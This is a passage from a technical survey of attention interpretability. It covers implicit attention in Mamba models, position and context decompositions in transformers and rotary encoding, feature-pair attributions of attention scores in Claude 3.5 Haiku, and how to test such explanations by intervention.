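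For the third token, suppose the dot products are 2, −1 and 3, each $\Delta_j$ is 1 and each $a_k$ is 0.5. The weights are then 0.5, −0.5 and 3. One is negative and they don't sum to 1, because there is no softmax. Ali and colleagues plotted absolute values, which made the heat maps resemble a transformer's but hid the signs. The original Mamba also has far more matrices to look at than a transformer, because each of a layer's many channels has its own.

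This matrix has an advantage over the one in a recurrent network with attention because its columns stand for the layer's inputs instead of accumulated states. If a layer carried information from "run" forward to "twice", the weight would appear at "run". An LSTM doesn't allow such an exact expansion, because its update passes the previous state through nonlinear functions.

But the expansion covers only part of a Mamba layer. Before the recurrence, a short convolution blends each token with the few before it, and afterwards a gate rescales the output. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, included both in the matrix. They tested it on an image classifier by blanking parts of the picture, starting with those given the most weight. Accuracy averaged 13.3% over the test, compared with 17.3% for the earlier matrix,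 so the new matrix was better at identifying the parts that mattered to the classifier.

The matrices, combined with gradients, can also outline objects in pictures. The version that included the whole layer labelled 79.6% of pixels correctly, compared with 72.4% for the recurrence alone and 70.0% for the version that left out only the convolution. Including more of the layer therefore doesn't always help if another part is missing.

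The weights also match word alignments poorly in translation. In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) fine-tuned four Mamba models and compared their implicit attention with German–English word links made by hand. Even in the best layer, the alignment error rate was 0.84 or 0.85. When they instead measured the length of each token's contribution vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues had done for transformers, the rate fell to between 0.44 and 0.52.

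The method has to split a nonlinear function into one part per token, which can only be done approximately. The error grew from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third. A Mamba-2 model retrained without that function had no such error, and its translations scored 83.3 on the quality measure COMET, against 83.4 for the original. When retraining is possible, removing the function therefore makes the decomposition exact with little loss in translation quality.

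A researcher can also remove individual cells from the matrix. Mamba-2 doesn't normally compute its matrix, so *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) rebuilt the layer to compute it, then removed the links from chosen tokens to the last one. Mamba-1 depended strongly on the final token and little on early ones, while Mamba-2 depended on the tokens more evenly. This is evidence that the output depends on these links.

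Attention sinks appear in these models too. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat et al., 2026) found that Falcon-Mamba-7B concentrates increasingly on the first token in deeper layers, so softmax can't be the only cause of sinks. The paper also proved that in a simplified version of Mamba, under certain conditions, all later tokens' vectors move towards the first token's vector or its exact opposite from almost every starting point. If something similar happens in real models, the later layers will have many nearly parallel vectors, and the weights on vectors pointing the same way will be hard to tell apart by their effects.

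### Checks for each architecture

The table lists where to start with each design. For transformers, it includes the one-word shift found in translation.

| Architecture | What a bright cell at position $t$ refers to | First check | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent without attention | There is no attention matrix | Compare states for the same word after different histories | Expecting averages by word and position to describe the state |
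| Recurrent with attention | A state that may contain any word read so far | Change an earlier word and compare the states at $t$ | Treating the state as the word, or a failed shuffling test as proof that attention is unused |
| Attention-only | The word at $t$ and its position | Swap words, then swap position vectors | Taking a large delta component for context |
| State-space | The layer's input at $t$ | Include the convolution and gate, and keep the signs | Reading the weights as proportions |
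| Hybrid | Depends on the type of layer | Analyse each type separately | Comparing brightness between softmax and implicit weights |
| Transformer | A state that self-attention may already have mixed | Measure the mixing, and check which output word each row belongs to | Treating all layers alike |

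## Separating position from context inside transformers

The hidden states in Aitken and colleagues' attention-only network contain no context because the network has no recurrence. A transformer has no recurrence either, but each of its self-attention layers can add context to the hidden states. Only the vectors that enter the first layer are free of context. After that layer, the state at "field" may contain information about "green".

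### Averaging over positions and sequences

Song and Zhong run a trained transformer on many sequences of equal length and split each hidden state of a layer into four parts:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $c$ is the sequence and $t$ the position. The table compares the parts with the temporal, input and delta components.

| Part | Definition | Counterpart |
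|---|---|---|
| $\mu$ | Average of all states | Included in every temporal component |
| $\text{pos}_t$ | Average state at position $t$, minus $\mu$ | The rest of the temporal component |
| $\text{ctx}_c$ | Average state in sequence $c$, minus $\mu$ | None |
| $\text{resid}_{c,t}$ | Whatever is left | None |

On the same data, $\mu + \text{pos}_t$ equals the temporal component, and $\text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$ equals the sum of the input and delta components. But the two methods divide the second sum differently, because Song and Zhong average over a sequence instead of over a word. In the earlier example, the states for AB are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which average to zero, as do the states for BA. So $\text{ctx}_c$ is zero for both sequences, and the identity of each letter is entirely in the residual. Song and Zhong acknowledge that their residual contains information about individual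 tokens and that they didn't study it thoroughly.

The sequence average mostly reflects the topic. In GPT-2, the sequence parts of passages from the same document had an average cosine similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.10 for passages from different documents.

### How much of a hidden state is position

These are the measurements for four models on the same collection of web text, averaged over layers.

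| Model | How it encodes position | Rank of position parts | Relative size | Cosine with sequence parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Adds a learned vector to each input | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BERT | Adds a learned vector to each input | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | Lowers scores as distance grows | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 | Rotates queries and keys | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The rank estimates how many independent directions stand out from noise. GPT-2's states have 768 entries, but its 512 position parts lie almost entirely in about 11 dimensions, where they follow a smooth spiral. For Llama 2, even a rank of 9 is an overstatement, because in layers 1 to 11 nearly all the size of its position parts lies along a single direction.

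Relative size compares how far the position parts extend along their strongest direction with how far the full states, minus $\mu$, extend along theirs. A value of 0.84 therefore doesn't mean that position makes up 84% of a state. In GPT-2, relative size stays above 0.97 up to layer 8, then falls to 0.48 in layer 11 and 0.08 in the last layer.

Song and Zhong give a cosine of about 0.1 for random vectors. In GPT-2, the position and context parts are closer to orthogonal than that, so a researcher can treat them as nearly separate. They overlap more than random vectors in Llama 2, where a researcher should be more careful.

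In a check similar to the zero-input run, Song and Zhong ran BLOOM on random tokens. The position parts kept much the same smooth shape, so they don't depend on meaningful text.

### Four products in an attention head

Write $p_t$ for the position part and $v_t$ for the sum of the sequence part and the residual, which this section calls the context part, although it includes the word itself. If $W$ combines a head's query and key matrices, and $\mu$ is left out, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

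$$a_{ij} = p_i^\top W p_j + p_i^\top W v_j + v_i^\top W p_j + v_i^\top W v_j$$

apart from a constant scaling. These are the nine products from before in four groups. GPT-2 normalises each hidden state before the projections, so the sum is exact only if the researcher splits the normalised states.

Song and Zhong applied this to heads involved in induction, in which a model continues a pattern it has already seen. For example, after "blue door red gate blue", the model predicts "door". One head attends to the preceding token and copies information about it forward, so the state at "door" includes information about "blue". A later head, at the second "blue", then attends to "door". The table shows both kinds of head at the second "blue", with invented scores and the two mixed products set to zero.

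| Head | | blue | door | red | gate | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | Position with position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Neighbour | Context with context | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neighbour | Attention weight | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Induction | Position with position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Induction | Context with context | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Induction | Attention weight | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

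In the heads that Song and Zhong plotted, attention to neighbours came mainly from the product of the position parts. Attention to identical tokens, or to the token after an identical one, came from the product of the context parts. They conclude that induction heads match token information and don't rely on memorised distances.

The evidence consists of plots of selected heads, described as representative without a count. The context part also combines the current word, earlier words and the topic, so the four products can't show that the match at "door" is with the copied "blue" rather than with "door" itself. Averaging the context parts over each word, as in the three-part split, would separate some of this mixture.

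Leaving out the global mean $\mu$ can cause problems. The softmax cancels its effect on the key side, but not on the query side, where it contributes $\mu^\top W p_j$ and $\mu^\top W v_j$. Song and Zhong say the global mean has little effect on their interpretations, but they add it back for their next measurement because it helps produce the pattern they are looking for.

That measurement finds where the product of the position parts is highest. In more than 43% of GPT-2's 144 heads, mostly in early layers, the product peaks at the token's own position for over 80% of positions. Since the position parts change smoothly, nearby positions get high values too, which favours local attention. But the other products may outweigh this one, so the result doesn't show that 43% of the attention matrices are diagonal.

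### Rotary encoding leaves the hidden state alone

Many current language models use rotary position encoding, which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. It divides each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair turns at its own speed. When the query at position $i$ meets the key at position $j$, only the difference between their rotations matters:

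$$a_{ij} = \sum_f |q_f|\,|k_f| \cos\left(\omega_f (i-j) + \varphi_f\right)$$

where $\omega_f$ is the speed of pair $f$ and $\varphi_f$ is the angle between its two arrows before rotation.

The rotation happens after the projections and adds nothing to the hidden state, so averaging hidden states by position can miss it completely. Suppose a head has one pair with a speed of 1 radian per token, every token has the same query and the same key, the product of their lengths is 10, and $\varphi$ is −1. The score is then 10 for the preceding token and 5.4 for both the current token and the one two places back. With four tokens, the preceding one gets 98% of the weight at the last position. The split would give no position part, although the head attends purely by position. In a longer text, the score would rise to 9.6 at a distance of seven tokens, so a head needs several speeds to pick out the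 preceding token reliably.

In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) found that heads in Gemma 7B that attend to the current or preceding token mostly use the fastest-rotating pairs of dimensions. But most of the length of queries and keys is in the slowest pairs, which turn by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. The researchers suspect that these pairs carry meaning, because distance hardly affects them. One head, which attends to an apostrophe only if it is the preceding token, uses both kinds. Its fast pairs appear to detect an apostrophe in that position, while a slow pair appears to direct attention to the start marker when there is no apostrophe.

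Real heads can come close to the example with identical queries and keys. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for heads in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B that put an average weight of at least 0.1 on the token a fixed number of places back, from zero to four. When the input was random tokens, most of these heads kept more than half of that weight. Before rotation, their queries or keys pointed in nearly the same direction for every token. In each model, a single direction accounted for more than 90% of the squared size of the queries, the keys or both, on average over these heads.

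Cheng and colleagues conclude that the rotation produces the pattern almost by itself. This follows if the keys are nearly identical, because the scores in a row can then vary only with position. If only the queries are identical, the keys may still differ by word and change the scores. The random-token test still supports the conclusion that these heads attend mainly by position. Attention to neighbours is therefore positional in these models, as in GPT-2, but much of the position information comes from the rotation instead of the hidden state.

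### Including the rotation in the check

A researcher can adapt the split to rotary models:

1. Save each head's queries and keys before rotation.
2. Split both into an overall mean, a position part and a context part.
3. Rotate every part according to its token's actual position, then take the nine products.

The products again add up to the score, because rotating a sum is the same as adding the rotated parts. The product of the two means depends only on distance, so it captures what averaging the hidden states would miss. *TriAttention* (2026) uses the same product to predict how a head's scores vary with distance, which works when queries and keys cluster closely around their means. The product of the position parts can now show any additional effect of absolute position.

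The overall mean of the keys has to stay in the calculation because rotation turns it by a different amount at each position. Without rotation, the softmax would cancel it, as it does RoBERTa's key biases. Cheng and colleagues attribute the near-identical queries and keys in the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B to large biases, so replacing those biases could well disrupt the pattern.

Some models rotate only part of each query and key. The score is then the sum of a rotated part and an unrotated part (*Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, 2025). The four original products still apply to the unrotated part.

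The swap test of Urrutia and colleagues needs no adjustment because it uses the final attention weights. They also applied the test to each rotary pair separately. In Gemma 2, slow pairs tended to follow the moved text, while moderately fast pairs tended to stay with the position. For some heads, the fastest pairs gave nearly uniform weights, so a fast pair doesn't by itself indicate sharp positional attention.

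Removing the rotation is a poor test of whether a head uses position. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) describes a head in a protein model that helps to predict methionine, the amino acid with which proteins usually begin. Removing the rotation didn't disrupt this prediction at the first position, but applying the rotation for a later position reduced the head's attention to the start marker. The rotation's role was to suppress the prediction elsewhere in the protein.

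### Position still reaches the hidden states

Rotary encoding adds no position vector, but hidden states can still acquire position information because, in a decoder-only model, the first token can attend only to itself, the second to two tokens, and so on. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, applied the averaging method to a 1.1-billion-parameter model with rotary encoding. After the first layer, only about the first four positions had clearly distinct averages, but by the seventh layer all positions did. The older finding that averages form an ordered pattern therefore still holds, even though position usually makes up much less of the state.

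They then removed parts of the value vectors of the first few tokens and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Removed | Small rotary model | Llama-3-8B | Yi-9B | Qwen1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.06 | 6.74 | 7.08 | 7.97 |
| The whole value | 11.98 | 16.27 | 8.03 | 9.51 |
| Overall mean and position part | 12.28 | 17.20 | 37.92 | 9.51 |
| Position part only | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 | 217 |

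Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that the first tokens anchor the position information of later ones. But removing only the position part does far more damage than removing the entire value, so lost information can't be the main cause. More likely, the first token is an attention sink with a value close to zero. Removing only the position part leaves the overall mean, a vector of ordinary size, which every later token then receives with a heavy attention weight.

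They also write that larger models are less affected by removing position information. This is true compared with their small model without position encoding, whose perplexity exceeded 1,000 in all three tests. But in the third row, perplexity doubled in the small rotary model and rose more than fivefold in the larger Yi-9B.

*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) uses regression to measure how much absolute position affects attention scores. The regression first predicts each head's scores from distance alone, with a separate free value for every distance, and then adds the two absolute positions as predictors. In three rotary models, adding the absolute positions explained on average only another 1.4% to 1.8% of the variance, though the figure reached 24% for one head in Mistral-7B. For most heads, distance captures nearly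 all of the positional effect that this test can detect. Removing the rotation made the added share two to three times as large, so the hidden states contain absolute position, which the rotation partly obscures.

Letting tokens also attend to later tokens reduced the added share to between 9% and 35% of its original size. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the reduction to the softmax, which divides by a sum over more tokens at later positions. This explanation is doubtful because they describe the regression as predicting scores before softmax, and the sum can't affect those scores within the same layer. The sum also scales all the weights in a row equally, so it can't determine which token gets the most weight.

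Their experiment with the start marker is more useful. Llama and Mistral put the same marker at the start of every text, so averaging by position attributes all of the marker's effects to its position. When the researchers moved the marker to position 8, counting from 0, the main attention sink moved with it, and one Llama head gave it an average weight of 0.92. But position 0 still received up to 0.59, and Qwen has a sink there without any marker, so coming first also matters. Song and Zhong excluded the first token from their measurements, which is a sensible precaution when using averages to explain a head's scores.

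## Explaining an attention head's scores by learned features

Averages by position and by word are too coarse for a language model, whose hidden states contain much more information. In "visiting Aunt Sally", the hidden state at "Sally" may encode that the word is a first name, that it follows "Aunt" and that it names an aunt. Averaging over every "Sally" in a large text collection would leave most of this information in the remainder, and an attention head may be matching on the information left there.

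### From averages to features

A researcher could compute an average for each such property, but would have to think of the property first. A sparse autoencoder learns the properties from data instead. It is a network that rebuilds each hidden state by adding up a few vectors from a long list, and researchers call these vectors features. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many features at once. The state at position $i$ becomes

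$$x_i = \sum_m f_m(x_i)\,d_m + b + e_i$$

where $d_m$ is the direction of feature $m$ and $f_m(x_i)$ is its activation, which is zero for most features. The bias $b$ is the same for every state, and the error $e_i$ is whatever the features miss. Like the delta component, the error makes the equation exact however good or bad the features are.

The list of features can be very long. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, used 24,576 features for GPT-2 small, whose states have 768 entries. A person or another language model names a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The name is therefore an interpretation that can be wrong or incomplete.

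### A score as a sum of feature pairs

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used features to explain attention scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. With $W$ again standing for a head's combined query and key matrices, the score is $x_i^\top W x_j$. Replacing both states with their sums gives

$$a_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} f_m(x_i)\,f_n(x_j)\; d_m^\top W d_n \;+\; B_{ij} \;+\; E_{ij}$$

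Here $B_{ij}$ collects the products that involve the bias but no error, and $E_{ij}$ collects those that involve an error. A product in the main sum is nonzero only if both its features are active. The 24,576 features make about 604 million pairs, but only a small fraction matter for any two positions. The researcher sorts the products by size and reads the names of the features in the largest ones.

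For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two strong feature pairs between the second "Mary" and "Sue", and only weak products between features from different pairs. The table shows this pattern with invented numbers. Activations are in brackets, and each cell is the product of the two activations and $d_m^\top W d_n$.

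| Feature at the second "Mary" | "Token after 'Mary'" at "Sue" (3) | "Name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sue" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 2 × 0 = 0 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" (1) | 1 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |

The four products add up to 5.3. If the bias terms add 0.5 and the error terms subtract 0.3, the score is 5.5. The head matches two properties independently here, so describing it only as attending to the token after an earlier "Mary" would leave out a large part of the score.

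### Completing a name

Given the simpler prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The attention weights show that some heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", but not why they attend to that word.

Kamath and colleagues first looked for the heads that mattered. For each head, they multiplied the attention weight by a measure of how strongly the head turns a given feature at the attended position into a given feature at the attending position. They call this product a head loading. Like Kobayashi and colleagues' contribution lengths, it combines the attention weight with what the head carries, but for one pair of features at a time.

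The scores of the heads with high loadings came mainly from features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, the researchers weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where these heads compute their scores, so the information available for copying stayed the same. Haiku stopped predicting "Sally" and produced generic names for aunts instead. The researchers had to make this change in roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, and they suspect this is because other heads compensate.

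They tested an example with opposites in the same way. Haiku completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand", and the attributions for the heads involved included an "opposite" feature on the query side. Weakening that feature made the model predict words close in meaning to "petit", such as "faible". Weakening "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

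### Choosing an answer and checking a claim

Another prompt asks what year the Second World War ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers B, and some of its heads attend to that option. Their scores came largely from a key-side "correct answer" feature interacting with the query-side bias and with a query-side feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. These heads therefore tend to attend to correct answers all the time, and more strongly when the model has to give one.

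Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" feature at option B, sometimes while also adding it at A or C, and report that the changes in Haiku's answer confirmed the mechanism. But some earlier computation must have marked 1945 as correct, and the mechanism does not explain how. The researchers traced that mark to features for the end of the war and for 1945 in that context, but error terms hid the rest of the computation.

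They also asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, and found two groups of heads that compared "banana" directly with the stated colour. They had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas first and compare that with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did. In what they call concordance heads, the features for yellow and banana together raise the score, and those for red and banana lower it. In discordance heads, these effects are reversed.

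This example shows how little a heat map may reveal. A concordance head attends from "yellow" to "banana" when the question contains "yellow", and a discordance head attends from "red" to "banana" when it contains "red". The bright cell is in the same place in both matrices, but the concordance head pushes the answer towards "Yes" and the discordance head pushes it towards "No".

The researchers kept the question about yellow but strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature in the query-side input to these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head of either kind could also reverse an answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads required a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through discordance heads, possibly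 because several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a claim.

The same heads behaved similarly when the question was whether 18 + 5 = 23. Features for numbers separated by intervals of 5 interacted with the feature for "5", raising the concordance heads' scores and lowering the discordance heads' scores. When 6 replaced 5 in the question, both effects reversed. Kamath and colleagues report no intervention for the sums, so the evidence consists of attention weights and attributions.

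### What the list of pairs leaves out

The list explains a score, but the weight also depends on the scores at other positions. Suppose the first "Mary" in the earlier example also has the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at 2, the same bias terms and nothing else. Its score is then 2.5, and if these were the only two positions, "Sue" would get 95% of the weight. The aunt-or-uncle pair is the second-largest product for "Sue", but it adds 2 to both scores, so it doesn't affect the weights. A researcher who looked only at the products for "Sue" would overestimate the pair's effect on the weight.

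Comparing each product across the row solves this problem, as it did for the nine products. Kamath and colleagues calculate the products at every position, including the negative products, but must look for the important inhibitory effects by hand. They have no automatic way to find out why a head did not attend elsewhere.

The list of features also leaves out position. Before a head can find "Sally" as the name of an aunt, other heads must move information about "Aunt" to the state at "Sally". Those heads had high scores mainly because a "first name" feature on the query side matched features for titles before names on the key side. But if the text also mentions Mr Jones, this match can't explain why "Sally" attends to "Aunt" rather than "Mr". Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored position in this analysis, and they report no intervention on this step. In the rotary models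 discussed earlier, attention to the preceding token comes mostly from the rotation. If Haiku works similarly, the list omits the main cause of this attention.

The error terms guarantee that the products add up to the score, so that sum doesn't support the explanation either. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues had earlier tried a harder test in *Progress on Attention*. They trained pairs of query and key features, allowed each query feature to interact only with its partner, and required the sum to reproduce a head's attention weights after softmax. With a reasonably small number of active features, they struggled to get the squared error down to about 25% of the variation in the weights. Around 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the fit, and adding more features didn't improve it. They suspected that pairs of single directions might be too simple to describe how attention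 patterns form.

### The same head on other texts

Kamath and colleagues chose a prompt and then explained the heads that mattered for it. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) start from a head instead. Their tool shows how the head behaves on a broad range of text and calculates the feature pairs for any bright cell in its attention matrix.

Sometimes the two approaches agree. One induction head attends from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream". Ordinary induction would require an earlier "gleam". The feature pairs show that this head instead matches the vowel sound in "dream" and copies what came next, the line break.

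Another head was already known to help the model track the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On other texts, it also does two unrelated things. The tokenizer splits some long words in two, such as "interpretability", and the head attends from "ability" back to "interpret". The head also attends from the second part of a split year to the first, such as from "776" to "1" in 1776. The head's queries, keys and outputs fall into three separate clusters, one for each behaviour.

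For individual years, the feature pairs matched "1" with the three digits after it, which suggested that the head responds to every year from 1000 to 1999. The researchers then tried each year in a fixed sentence, and the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had shown this limit. An attribution explains one score at a time, so it can't show where the behaviour stops.

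Luger and colleagues also returned to the head that selects answers in multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head also helps classify sentiment and follow a dialogue, where it seems to attend to whatever content the model has marked as relevant and is about to use. The features for "correct answer" and for other kinds of relevant content are nearly orthogonal in the hidden state, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. They think these are probably all one general behaviour, but they aren't fully convinced, partly because their description is too vague to test against every example.

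A head that attends between places was harder to understand. To test a guess about it, the researchers wrote 185 sentences, each stating that five cities are in one country when one of them is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Chance would give 20%. The head's query for a country had an average cosine of −0.47 with its keys for that country's own cities, and 0.01 with its keys for cities elsewhere. In the hidden states, a country and its own cities had a cosine of 0.17, so the head's projections reverse the sign.

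On ordinary text, the pattern was much less clear. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". The largest feature pair matched Ivory Coast with Zambia, because an earlier head had copied information about Zambia into the state at "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the weight on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, as one would expect if the head avoids places that belong together.

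But that drop exaggerates the effect. When the researchers tried the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27, so a typical replacement produces about three-quarters of the fall from 0.87 to 0.08. Zambia gets less weight than most countries, which supports the explanation, but something specific to Ivory Coast must also have contributed to the original weight.

An explanation can therefore be right about one task without describing the head's behaviour in general. "Selects the correct option" fits the multiple-choice prompts, and "attends to the odd one out" fits the 185 sentences, but many of the examples for the places head in ordinary text don't clearly fit. A researcher should say which inputs an explanation covers and look for its limits by varying them, as Luger and colleagues did with the years. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey described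 how the Anthropic team behind this work had shifted from seeking complete accounts of models, which have proved difficult, towards research with nearer-term uses in safety.

### Other ways to divide a score

Query-key attribution requires features that have already been learned and named. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) and *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) avoid this requirement by working with a head's queries and keys or with its weight matrices. Friedman and colleagues keep the features but turn them into general rules.

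| Work | What it assumes | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Kamath and colleagues | The learned features are the right units | Changed features in the scores of selected heads |
| Lee and colleagues | The researcher knows which property to look for | Swapped that property between two keys |
| Friedman and colleagues | One feature per token decides the match, and the same key feature drives the output | Predicted when an output feature is active, and inserted distracting words |
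| Franco and colleagues | The main directions of a head's query-key matrix correspond to features | Removed the parts they found, and compared the effect with removing random ones |

**Comparing matching and non-matching keys.** Lee and colleagues start from a property, such as being a fruit. They multiply each entry of a query by each entry of a key that has the property, and average the resulting tables over many examples. They do the same with keys that lack the property and subtract:

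$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\,k_+^\top] - \mathbb{E}[q\,k_-^\top]$$

Anything the two kinds of key share cancels out. A singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into paired directions ordered by strength, then gives the directions along which queries and keys match on that property.

They first trained single heads on an artificial task with two known properties. The method found the right number of dimensions for each property as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. When it had too few, the properties shared dimensions and the method could not separate them.

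They then studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B that pick out items of one category, such as the fruits in a mixed list. Swapping the category directions between the keys of two items moved far more attention from one to the other than swapping random directions did. But some attention stayed where it was, so the heads must also use other information.

The researchers found it interesting that each category needed only one direction, but this may partly follow from the method. All the queries for one category have the same target, and if they vary independently of the keys, $\Delta C$ is the average query multiplied by the difference between two average keys. Such a product always has exactly one pair of directions, however complicated the category is.

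In a second experiment, the prompt listed nine objects in lettered boxes and asked which box held one of them, such as the jam. The heads used both the object's identity and its place in the list. Swapping either one between the keys of two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. The researchers also divided individual scores into a part for order, a part for identity and an unexplained remainder. Where the directions for order and identity overlap, the shared portion of the score is counted under whichever part they remove first, just as the order of averaging matters when words favour certain positions.

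Friedman and colleagues wanted to describe attention heads with rules that apply to any text. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of every head in GPT-2 small, and searched for pairs of input features that activate each output feature. One output feature in the first layer is active at "then" when "If" came earlier. Another is active at "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, unless the address contains "twitter".

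The second rule involves competition between positions, which a list of products for one position misses. "Twitter" matches "com" more strongly than "://" does, so it draws attention away from "://" while contributing almost nothing to the output feature itself. Such distractors are common even in the first layer, affecting over a quarter of features according to the paper's abstract and over a third according to its introduction. On average, each copy of a distracting word added to the start of a text, up to four, lowered the output feature's activation further. Some features also depend on counts, such as one whose activation tends to rise as the word "games" is repeated.

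About 100 simple rules were enough to describe most output features well, though the rules worked less well in later layers. The test was fairly easy because the rules only had to distinguish the texts with the highest activations from random texts in which the feature was inactive. Random texts rarely contain near misses, such as an unrelated "If" and "then", so an overly broad rule could still score well. The researchers acknowledge this weakness.

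**Removing parts until attention moves.** Franco and colleagues call their method ACC++, after "attention-causal communication". They apply a singular value decomposition to $W$, which writes the score as

$$a_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot x_j)$$

where $u_k$ and $v_k$ are paired directions for the query and key sides and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the pair. The hidden state is itself a sum of what earlier heads and layers wrote, so each candidate part is what one of these components wrote along one direction. The procedure is:

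1. Choose a cell with a high attention weight.
2. Rank the candidates by their effect on that weight, including their effect on competing positions.
3. Remove them in that order, recomputing the softmax each time.
4. Stop when the weight falls below a threshold, usually 2.5 divided by the number of available positions. With 20 positions, that is 0.125.

This addresses two of the gaps in query-key attribution. The ranking accounts for competition between positions, and the researchers apply the positional rotation to the hidden states before splitting them.

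The method assumes that the directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ correspond to meaningful features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) examines this assumption, starting with a small model whose features are known. The assumption can't hold for every feature if a head uses more features than it has dimensions, because a singular value decomposition gives only orthogonal directions, and no more of them than the head has dimensions.

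The procedure continues until the attention weight falls, so that fall isn't evidence for the method. Better evidence is that removing these parts changed the model's performance on a language task more than removing random parts did. To find out whether the parts were interpretable, the researchers had a language model describe each one from the texts where it was strongest. A language model judge then used the description to try to tell those texts from random ones. It did better than chance for 63% of the parts in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. The judge could beat chance and still make many mistakes, so these figures don't mean that the descriptions were accurate.

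The language task was to complete sentences such as "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". In GPT-2 small, the same head attends to the correct name whether it comes first or second in the opening pair, but it uses different signals in each case. When the correct name comes second, as "Kelly" does here, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and the head matches that mark. When it comes first, the head relies on more general cues about repeated and parallel structure. In Pythia-160M, the explanation depended more on the wording of the sentence, such as whether it began with "Then" or "While".

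## Changing the supposed cause of an attention pattern

A complete list of the contributions to an attention score doesn't show which ones the network relies on. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that most earlier heads in GPT-2 small write something into the directions that a later head's queries or keys read. All these contributions enter the score, but one may add the same amount to every position in the row, be too small to affect which position gets the most weight, or feed a head that has no effect on the output. To find out whether the network relies on a contribution, a researcher has to change it and run the rest of the network.

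Permuting the weights or making them uniform tests whether the output depends on them, regardless of what produced them. The test here instead changes a hidden state, query or key, and lets the network compute new weights from it. In a transformer, changing a whole hidden state also changes the value computed from it and the input to other heads. If the output then changes, the weights may have changed, or they may have stayed the same and been applied to a different value. To test why the network put weight on "field", the researcher should change only the copy of its state used to compute the key. Kamath and colleagues took a similar precaution when they weakened features in Claude 3.5 Haiku only where the heads compute their scores.

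A test of this kind has five steps:

1. Write down in advance how the attention weights and the output should change.
2. Change one component, in the query or the key only.
3. Hold the values and the other components at their original settings.
4. Repeat with a random change of equal size.
5. Repeat on inputs that vary in length, wording and word order.

The random change is a weak control because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly orthogonal to most directions that matter. A stronger control makes a change of the same size to a component that the explanation treats as irrelevant.

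### Patching and freezing

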